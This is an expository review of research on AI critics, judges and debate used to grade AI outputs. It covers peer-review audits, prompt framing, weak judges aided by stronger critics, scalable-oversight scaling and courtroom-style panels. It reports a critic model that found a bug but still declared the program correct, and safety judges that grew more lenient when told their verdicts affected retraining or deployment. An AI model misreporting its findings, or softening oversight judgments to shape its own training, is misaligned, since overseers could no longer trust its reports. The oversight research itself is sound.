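Because nearly half of their notes were sound, You and colleagues could measure false alarms. If a test contains only faulty documents, a critic can score well by complaining about everything. If a critique of a scientific paper makes twenty complaints and one matches the planted error, the other nineteen may be invented or may be genuine mistakes in the original paper.

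Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, dealt with this by including a clean copy of every paper. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made three more copies of each, usually planting four errors per copy. The 357 errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency, and ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign in a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Twelve AI systems critiqued the papers but did not decide whether to accept them.

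Even a clean copy can contain real mistakes, so a complaint about one may be correct. A panel of AI models assessed most of the complaints, and software checked those about numbers and mathematics. The false-flag rate in the table is the share of a system's complaints about clean copies that were clearly false. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models with programs that check calculations and retrieve cited papers.

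| System | Planted errors found: astrophysics | Planted errors found: machine learning | False-flag rate: astrophysics | False-flag rate: machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |

Neither the detection rate nor the false-flag rate is enough alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the one-sentence request had the lowest false-flag rate on the machine-learning papers, 3.5%, but found only 11% of the planted errors there. The detailed instructions improved GPT-5.5's detection on those papers by 17 points. Its false-flag rate rose even though its false complaints fell from 12 to 9, because its total complaints fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69. An author would probably care more about the number of false complaints than about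 their share. These false-flag rates are shares of complaints, so they cannot be compared directly with BLUEmed's 25%, which is a share of sound documents.

Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Across the systems built on leading models, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints.

The false-flag figures may favour Skepthical, because its own mathematics checker assessed every system's mathematical complaints, including Skepthical's. A person checked the AI panel's work on only one paper, and only for detection.

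### Instructions to be critical

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would be an easy way to catch more errors. No published experiment appears to have given this simple instruction to human or AI reviewers of AI behaviour and reported both false acceptances and false alarms. Some experiments are similar, but most of them used material other than AI behaviour.

The clearest evidence concerns code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty versions of more than 700 programs and asked whether each version met its requirements. The models had no separate critic and could not run tests. One prompt asked only for a yes or no answer, while a longer one also asked the model to explain the problem and fix the code if it answered no.

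On one set of tasks, the longer prompt, which asked for a verdict and then an explanation and a fix, reduced GPT-4o's false acceptances from 19 to almost none but raised its false alarms from 184 to 451 out of roughly 510 correct programs. The request for a fix seems to have biased the model toward finding a fault. Writing the explanation could not have caused the extra rejections, because the verdict came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results changed in the same direction, but less. On another set of tasks, however, asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation increased its false acceptances and reduced its false alarms.

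Jin and Chen also classified the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example of the error. Another 14% relied on requirements the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling reviewers to ignore these would probably not help much.

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested how prompt wording affects the number of errors models report in short English passages. Telling models that a text had errors, instead of asking whether it did, made little difference for most of them, but stating a number had a large effect. When the prompt overstated the number of errors by two, the GPT and Claude models nearly always reported exactly the stated number. In one case, GPT-4o found a single genuine error when the prompt gave no number.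 When told to expect six, it repeated that error and added five unsupported ones. Every passage contained at least three errors, so the experiment did not measure how often these wordings would lead a model to report errors in a flawless text.

Giving a judge a strict persona may have less effect. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small AI judges with six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, and the accuracy of the best judges varied by at most 0.55%. These judges were given the correct answers, which left little room for a persona to affect their verdicts. Overall accuracy could also hide a small shift between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

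The nearest evidence on AI behaviour itself comes from *Context Over Content* (2026), which tested AI judges that decide whether a model's responses are unsafe. The judges generally became more lenient when given context about the consequences of their verdict, such as retraining or deployment. In the most affected case, the share of responses that DeepSeek-R1 classed as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The responses had not changed, so a judge's strictness can depend on factors unrelated to the quality of the work.

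### Catching more errors without more false alarms

Having an AI reviewer check more carefully may work better than making it more suspicious. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review 90 AI-written changes to a software project at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does. The model could write and run its own tests. It accepted 67% of the 55 wrong changes at the lowest setting and 45% at the highest, and it rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes at both. If one change in six were wrong, as in a larger collection from the same project, accepting only the changes this reviewer approved at the highest setting would raise the share of correct changes from 83% to 91%.

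This result depends on strict tests. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test checked behaviour that the original request may not have required, so some apparent false acceptances may have been sound judgments. Without those 32 changes, the difference between low and high effort was no longer statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for a company whose software relies on AI code review.

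Reviewers' accuracy also depends on the material they can consult. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving an AI judge the source text raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. Stating the requirements reduced false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised them from 12.4 to 20.9, so the improvement came from the content of the extra material, not its length.

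Access to the papers a manuscript cites may not be enough, however. Claude Code, a programming agent that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, could download them but never did. Skepthical, which was required to retrieve them, found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code with detailed instructions. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

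A practical test can also catch an error that all the critics miss. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a supposed vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 AI agents reviewed the claim and all endorsed it, even those told to argue against it. A single test then showed that the vulnerability did not exist.

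## A critic and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles

Most of the experiments on critics for summaries and code used human reviewers. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic also helps an AI judge that is weaker than the model it grades. The judge could see the whole problem and answer. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had found little benefit from debate in that setting.

### Tasks, models and formats

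The tasks were 976 competition programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. Each ARC puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote the answer and also acted as critic, while a weaker model from the same developer judged. The difference in ability between the two models varied a lot. Qwen3.5-122B solved 74% of the programming problems on its own, and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%.

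Each judge graded answers in four ways: directly, after open consultancy (the baseline Roger had proposed), after a full debate and after a shorter one. In open consultancy, the answer's author made two speeches. In a full debate, the critic first said whether it agreed and gave reasons, and then both sides made two speeches. The shorter debate ended after the critic's opening.

### Where debate helped

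The table gives macro-F1 scores. The critic's score is calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report, and covers its initial decision to agree or disagree.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after debate | Debate's gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 14.0 points |
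| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 points |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, although the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The differences in the last two were not statistically significant.

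Compared with open consultancy, debate mainly reduced false acceptances. The next table lists false acceptances, then false alarms, as percentages of all verdicts in the three pairings where debate helped.

| Judge | Alone | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |

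Debate reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, measured as a share of all answers. These are large reductions, because most answers were right and only wrong ones can be falsely accepted. For example, about 26% of the programs by Qwen3.5-122B were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong ones after hearing only the author, and 33% after a debate.

Opus 4.5, however, accepted slightly more wrong answers after a debate than when judging alone, but it improved overall because it rejected fewer right ones. On the puzzles, an author's explanation helped judges recognise correct rules but also made wrong rules more convincing. In nearly all the false acceptances there, the judge checked the grid against the author's rule without properly testing that rule on the examples. A critic helped when it gave the judge something else to check.

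### A better critic and a judge who checks

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was about 20, 18 and 12 points higher than that of the judge working alone. The smaller Qwen critic was less than a point better than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was about 6 points worse.

A more familiar measure, whether a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, did not predict the results. The stronger model was better at checking in all five pairings. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but graded 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. A critic who agreed with everything would grade as many answers correctly as the author had solved, so doing better than that is easy.

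The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code on an input or deriving a puzzle's rule. Among correct verdicts, judges in the three successful pairings had done such work 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The rate for the gpt-oss judge fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the rate for the smallest Qwen judge fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person reviewed a sample of these classifications, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be due to sampling.

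The evidence is weaker for the second condition than for the first. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a judge who rarely checks has a much better critic.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post that accompanies the paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report how the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, varied with whether the critic was right. Qwen3.5-35B had almost always done some checking, yet its recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge was probably just "rubber stamping" the critic's view. Problems that mislead a critic are likely to be harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the difference. But a judge can also trace an input or two without testing the claim that matters, and Claude Opus would have counted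 that as checking.

### A tree that cannot exist

One of the paper's transcripts concerns a program that receives two numbers, n and s, and must construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if none exists. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The sum is smallest when all the other nodes are directly below the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, for a total of 2n − 1, or 5 for a tree with three nodes.

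The program, written by Qwen3.5-122B, rejected s as too low only if it was below n. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree with a sum of 5. When the judge graded this program alone, it repeated the examples from the problem, tried one trivial case and accepted the program.

In the debate, the critic also accepted the program. It had traced five inputs, including n = 2 and s = 2, for which it wrongly gave "Yes" as the expected answer. While preparing its first speech, it worked out that the minimum was 2n − 1 and that the program would fail on that input. It then recalled an instruction not to change its position and wrote that the program was correct. The judge traced the code with n = 3 and s = 3, found the error and rejected the program with 95% confidence. It also marked the critic as wrong.

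In their summary, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with bringing up the lower bound and the judge with checking it. But the critic's stated position was that the program had no bugs. Its speech seems to have included its reasoning, since the author's reply defends the program on the input n = 2 and s = 2. The judge may therefore have taken the bound from the speech. In their similar example of a successful debate about a puzzle, the critic noticed that the answer contained a second copy of the test grid, but decided that this was not necessarily wrong and agreed with the answer. The judge reconsidered the second copy and rejected the answer. The judge overruled the critic in both examples, although the recall figures suggest that judges usually followed the critic.

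The paper's example of a failed debate, from the gpt-oss pairing, is a dispute over blocking points on a grid. The paper faults the judge for ignoring a valid counterexample at n = 0, but the program handles that case on a separate line and prints the right answer, so the judge was right to dismiss the objection. The judge's mistake was missing the program's real fault, which the critic had also missed.

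Critics also invented faults. On the programming problems, they wrongly objected to a correct program in 3% to 11% of all cases, compared with under 2% for the puzzles. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that reduced a counter, so it got the wrong output. When the author pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false trace is easy to believe if the judge cannot run the program, whereas a judge can check a false puzzle rule against several examples.

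### Extra advice, prompts and rebuttals

To see whether the extra text and computation explained debate's gains, Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary test of double consultancy, in which each adviser wrote and defended its own answer. With the larger Qwen models, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, but the rise was not significant and the score was still far below debate's 0.83. With the smaller models, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638. This second result is weak evidence about the cause of debate's gains, because debate had not helped that pairing. Elasky and colleagues did not run the test on the puzzles.

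The judge's instructions mattered more. The original prompt for programming problems told the judge to trace an example, to treat the author's defence as biased, to reject a program only with a specific failing input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and ran the judge again on the same transcripts from the larger Qwen models.

| Judge and prompt | Alone | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain over consultancy |
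|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

With the simpler prompt, debate scores barely changed, but the judge did better without a critic, so the gain from adding one shrank. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that had lowered the judge's score without a critic. Elasky and colleagues think the sceptical instructions led the judge to reject correct programs. In one transcript, the judge claimed that a program overwrote the last item in a list, although the line above prevented this. These false alarms can't be the full explanation, because they made up only 3.5% of verdicts in consultancy, and eliminating them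 all would have raised macro-F1 to about 0.73, not 0.77. The simpler prompt must also have reduced false acceptances, perhaps because it no longer told the judge to favour "correct" when in doubt.

A simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because the judge more often produced verdicts that the software could not read. Nobody repeated the puzzle experiments with another prompt, so the gains there could also depend on the wording.

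Rebuttals made little difference. In the three successful pairings, the verdict after a full debate matched the verdict after the critic's opening 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 was about the same. With the smallest Qwen judge, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the judge was no more accurate overall. Stopping after the opening roughly halved the text the models processed. A single critique therefore seems to be enough for grading finished answers, although rebuttals might still be useful during training.

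### Testing a pair of models before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge before relying on them, using a small sample of the intended work in which each answer is already known to be right or wrong. They suggest first having the judge and the critic grade the answers separately and comparing their macro-F1 scores, then running some short debates and reading the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims.

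Suppose a company tries two pairs of models on 200 answers, 140 right and 60 wrong. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone: right answers accepted | 130 of 140 | 130 of 140 |
| Judge alone: wrong answers rejected | 24 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| Judge alone: macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Critic: right answers accepted | 133 of 140 | 132 of 140 |
| Critic: wrong answers rejected | 45 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
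| Critic: macro-F1 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Debates in which the judge tested the critic's claim | 36 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

Pair A passes. Its critic catches 21 more wrong answers than the judge does alone, and the judge usually tests the critic's claims. Pair B fails on both counts, and the company would do better to use that pair's judge alone than to pay for longer debates. Pair B has the better judge, so testing only the judges' ability would have ranked the pairs in the wrong order.

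The test has no established pass mark. With only 60 wrong answers, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. The sample also has to resemble the real work, because a critic that finds bugs well in short programs may miss them in a large codebase.

Since the critic is much better than the judge, the company could use the critic's verdict directly. In the experiments, that verdict would have been about as accurate as the judge's verdict after a debate. The reason to keep a separate judge is that a stronger model may not be trustworthy, but these experiments did not include a critic that was trying to mislead.

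### Objections and replies

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The successful pairings were also the most capable and included both puzzle pairings, so general ability or task type might explain some of the difference. For the two unsuccessful pairings, the data rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points but not a smaller one.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues rewrote their forum post and added three pairings on competition mathematics. Debate beat open consultancy in two of them, and in five of the eight pairings overall. It did less well against direct judging. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 alone, and the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.575 after a debate and 0.625 alone. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with a debate, scoring 0.690 against 0.641. Mathematics is also an awkward test of a critic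 because the answer key covers only the final number. In the first version of the post, Elasky and colleagues described models reaching correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on recently published olympiad problems. A critic that rejects such a solution because of a real error is marked wrong.

Another concern is that every critic came from the same family of models as its judge. Lee, a commenter on the post, said such models might understand each other's arguments unusually well but also share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were more likely and said they would test models from different families.

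A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned the use of macro-F1, which gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers. If half of the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by accepting 50% of them but only about 0.40 by accepting 90%. Since consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, debate could look better for this reason alone.

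In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges with the same acceptance rates would have scored on the programming problems with the larger Qwen models. These judges would have scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point, whereas the measured difference was 14 points. They also used Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. It is zero for any judge who guesses, regardless of how often they say yes. Debate was significantly better on this measure in all five successful pairings. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on the programming problems and about 11 points in each puzzle pairing. These results answer the objection well, at least for the comparison with consultancy.

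The same commenter also argued that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, and that the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grader that gets help from extra model calls. The commenter thought scalable oversight needs tests in which one side is trying to win with a false answer. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its position to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they had called the exchange "collaborative" in the instructions.

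The researchers plan to train models in both this collaborative kind of debate and a zero-sum one. In the collaborative version, a critic and author who disagreed would receive opposite rewards. If they agreed, they would get nothing for a right answer and both lose for a wrong one, which would remove the benefit of agreeing just to be safe. The experiments so far show that an accurate second opinion can help a weaker judge, but not whether an opponent can protect the judge from a model that is trying to deceive it.

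### Stronger judges and stronger debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial debate on a wider range of models, 13 in all, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to a 2025 version of GPT-4o. Two debaters had to defend opposite answers, speaking in turn over three rounds, and the judge could not consult any source text. The debates used 20 questions from each of four datasets.

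Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. The judge won by choosing the right answer; otherwise the debaters won. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. On common misconceptions, QuALITY and a set of logic problems, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose the wrong answer. This would be expected if the honest side improves as much as the dishonest one. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, neither rating changed much with general ability.

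Khan and colleagues had found, more encouragingly, that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The results of Elasky and colleagues also differ in that replacing the judge with a much larger model hardly changed the judge's score after a debate. The larger judge was the same model as the critic, so the critic had less to add. Engels and colleagues did not test judges without a debate, so their results show that better models make better judges but not how much the debate contributed.

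They also used the ratings to estimate how debate would perform in a chain, in which a trusted model judges a stronger one, which then judges a still stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does. When the last model was 400 Elo points above the first judge in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7%. A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time.

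## Prosecutor, defender and judge: panels that score AI answers

Many AI answers differ in quality even when they contain no errors. One summary may be more coherent than another, or one reply more helpful. Several systems grade such answers with panels modelled on a courtroom, sometimes with a jury as well as a judge. Because there is no answer key, the designers mostly measure success by how closely the panels agree with human ratings.

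### A score attacked and defended

*CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) assigns copies of one language model the roles of grader, critic and defender. The grader scores a text, for example from 1 to 5 for coherence, and explains the score. The critic then challenges the score as thoroughly as it can, but it may accept a score it finds justified. The defender looks for faults in the criticism. The grader reads both responses and revises its score, and the cycle repeats until the critic or the defender ends it.

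In one of the paper's examples, the grader scored a summary's coherence as 3, while people had scored it as 2. The critic argued for 1. The defender called that too harsh and suggested 2, and the grader agreed. In another example with the same starting scores, the critic argued for 2 and the defender for keeping the 3, and the grader sided with the critic.

Kumar and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 summaries of news articles and 360 replies in conversations. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when a system ranks the outputs in the same order as people do and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The table gives average results with GPT-4o.

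| System | Evaluators | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | One grader | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| ChatEval | Several models in discussion | 0.524 | 0.652 |
| DEBATE | A grader and a critic | 0.592 | 0.685 |
| CourtEval | A grader, a critic and a defender | 0.621 | 0.736 |

DEBATE has a critic but no defender, so comparing it with CourtEval gives a rough idea of what a defender adds. On summaries, most of the improvement over a single grader came with the critic, and the defender added about 0.03. On conversations, the critic and the defender contributed roughly equal amounts. Different teams designed the two systems, so they may also differ in other ways.

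Some of the other results need checking. In the Gemini Pro results for the conversations, the paper reports two correlations for each of four qualities, and CourtEval scores exactly 0.010 higher than DEBATE on all eight. Gaps between separately measured correlations would normally vary.

Each cycle takes about three times as long as a single grader. Agreement improved up to the fourth cycle, and running all four takes about 12 times as long as a single grader. With GPT-4o, rating one quality of one summary cost about 3.8 cents. None of the baselines was a single grader given the same amount of computation, so the extra computation might explain part of the gain.

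### Advocates before a jury

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a system that compares two answers to the same question. Advocates argue for the answer assigned to them and try to be persuasive, not impartial. A moderator, which the paper calls the judge, scores the arguments on six criteria and gives feedback. Five jurors then read the whole transcript and vote without deliberating. Each juror has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker, but all run on GPT-4 Turbo. The majority decides, and the moderator's scores break ties.

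D3 has a short and a long version. In the short one, three advocates for each answer write at the same time, and the system merges their arguments into one case. In the long one, one advocate for each answer argues for up to five rounds, responding to the moderator's feedback and the opponent's last argument.

The long version stops early if the gap between the two sides' scores settles or the debate exceeds a length limit. In 1,200 debates, 58% ended by the second round, and the rule cut the amount of text by 40% compared with always running five rounds. When Harrasse and colleagues continued debates past the stopping point, only 6% of the verdicts changed.

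They compared the verdicts with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. The token counts are per comparison.

| System | Agreement with people | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 2,800 |
| D3, short version | 85.1% | 3,050 |
| D3, long version | 86.3% | 4,650 |

The long version used about 5.5 times as much text as a single judge, but only 1.2 points of its advantage came from the extra rounds. On two other benchmarks, D3 beat the single judge by 14 to 16 points. The advantage was smaller when a weaker model, Llama 3 70B, filled all the roles. On 100 questions, the short version then scored 73.9%, compared with 68.3% for a single judge and 73.1% for ChatEval.

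### A checklist for harmful responses

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) used a similar panel to decide whether a tested model gave a harmful response. Three fairly small models from different developers take turns as grader, critic and defender. The grader breaks the response into claims and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about it. The critic attacks the grader's answers, the defender responds, and the grader updates the checklist. After two rounds, a majority vote settles each item. If the critic and defender always voted for their own sides, their votes would cancel out and the grader would decide alone.

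Three of the checklist items are critical: whether the response is complete, whether it contains real values instead of placeholders, and whether it is specific enough for someone to act on. A fixed formula turns the checklist into a score from 1 to 10. A response that meets any one critical item scores at least 7, which counts as misbehaviour under the lenient rule. The strict rule requires all three critical items. Over three runs of 42 tests, 98% to 100% of the tests counted as misbehaviour under the lenient rule and 67% to 79% under the strict rule.

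There is little evidence that the panel judges well. On 34 human-labelled responses, it caught 19 of the 20 harmful ones but also flagged 5 of the 14 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 36%. With so few harmless responses, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 65%. Shen and colleagues also used these responses to set the passing score, and they describe the exercise as a sanity check. They give no accuracy figures for a single judge, and their cost estimate of 6.7 cents per test excludes the panel.

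### Votes, personas and prompts

CourtEval and D3 both agreed with people more than a single grader did, but they also used more computation, more votes and different prompts. Harrasse and colleagues separated the effects of some of these differences by changing the jury in the short version of D3.

| Jury | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% |
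| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% |

One juror without a persona had the same agreement score as the single judge in the main experiment, which received no advocates' arguments. Either the juror received those arguments and they did not improve agreement, or it did not receive them and the experiment did not isolate their effect. In both cases, the measured gain came from adding jurors and personas, with no sign that opposition caused it. Personas raised agreement by 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and role-play, but by only 0.5 points on coding, mathematics and factual questions.

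The single judge may also have had a poor prompt. *A test of the Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) method* (Burleigh, 2025) examined an earlier form of D3's long version, which had a reported gain of 6% to 8% over a single judge. That judge's prompt asked the model to add up its own scores, which language models often do badly, and did not clearly ask for reasons before scores. The D3 paper prints the same prompt for its own baseline.

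Burleigh wrote a new prompt that asked for a short analysis before each score, and used software to combine the scores. On 500 MT-Bench comparisons with GPT-4o mini, the single judge's agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.364, compared with 0.215 for the debate method. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

The code published with the post does not test the debate method, so this result is not strong evidence against it. Both advocates receive instructions to argue for the first candidate, and the model that scores the candidates never receives their arguments. It gets the same prompt as the single judge, with randomness turned off, so the two methods should have produced nearly identical scores. It is unclear from the code why the results differ so much.

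The criticism of the baseline prompt is still reasonable, because comparing a carefully designed panel with a hastily prompted judge partly measures prompt quality. Elasky and colleagues found that simplifying the judge's prompt roughly halved the gain from debate on programming problems.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, also found that a simple grader is hard to beat. The researchers compared a single prompt containing the whole rubric with four more complex methods: having a model rewrite the rubric, checking listed items one at a time, splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and optimising the prompt automatically. They measured the average distance between each grader's scores and experts' scores, as a share of the scoring scale.

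When GPT-4.1 graded whether models had complied with harmful requests, the single rubric had an average error of 9.8%, while the three alternatives tested had errors ranging from 23.5% to 46.9%. On student essays, the differences were smaller, and the rewritten rubric did slightly better than the original (13.1% against 13.4%). Checking one item at a time sometimes helped smaller models. On biology questions, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

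The study's headline result, an error reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares stronger models with weaker ones using the same rubric, not the single rubric with the complex methods. None of the methods had opposed graders. The study is therefore a reason to compare courtroom panels with a well-written single rubric, but it does not show which would work better.

### When evaluators discuss their verdicts

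Giving evaluators opposed roles should at least stop them from agreeing too quickly. Without assigned sides, they can persuade each other to accept a mistake. Laddha and colleagues tested this with their small AI judges, again giving them the correct answer to each problem. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. The researchers call this debate, but no judge was assigned a side.

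No group beat its strongest member working alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B together reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for one copy, and the best group of different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives models little to discuss, so a model that is confidently wrong can persuade a judge that had been right.

ChatEval also relies on discussion among models with personas such as a critic, a psychologist and a scientist, and combines their judgments afterwards. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether this makes verdicts more consistent. Judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders, because a consistent judge prefers the same answer whichever comes first.

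The table gives the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts. The six answers came from models of varying ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

| Judge | Easy, alone | Easy, ChatEval | Hard, alone | Hard, ChatEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.9% | 33.4% | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18.0% | 26.1% | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Discussion made verdicts less consistent in three of the four cases. The exception depends on a weak baseline, because the lone judges in this comparison didn't explain their verdicts. When Qwen3-30B explained its verdicts, it was inconsistent on 41.3% of the hard pairs, compared with 51.8% for ChatEval. Feng and colleagues also tried ChatEval with one round instead of two, with a different persona, and with models speaking at the same time, but every version was still less consistent than a judge alone.

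One likely cause is what Kumar and colleagues call the agreement problem. In their tests of ChatEval, once one model had given a convincing reason for a wrong score, others tended to accept it. Laddha and colleagues explain their own results similarly.

Another possible cause is that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, which Feng and colleagues consider a general source of inconsistency. When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair, inconsistency fell by 16%. A discussion that brings up new considerations for each pair could increase inconsistency.

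A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it always chooses the longer answer. But across 13 models, the less consistent judges tended to make more errors on questions with known answers.

Panels did slightly better when their members voted without discussion. In the same study, a panel of three strong models from two developers was inconsistent on 24.5% of the hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for the best of the three alone. Laddha and colleagues tested all ten panels of three that could be formed from their five best judges. The best panel was 89.61% accurate and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference smaller than the sampling error.

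### Why shared errors limit a panel

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right about 80% of answers, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel is right 89.6% of the time. But suppose 15% of the answers contain something that misleads every judge, such as a subtle fault they all overlook, and each judge independently misjudges another 5%. The panel is then right only about 84% of the time.

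| Judges on the panel | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 85.0% |

When judges mostly make the same errors, the panel's accuracy cannot exceed 85%, because they all misjudge the misleading answers. The first two extra judges provide nearly all of the possible gain.

Laddha and colleagues describe the same limit with a formula. If each of K judges has error rate ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

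ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

A panel of K judges has the same variance as K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges. The variance therefore shrinks in proportion to the number of judges when ρ is 0, and does not shrink at all when ρ is 1. The correlation in the example is about 0.71, so by this measure three judges are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 1.4.

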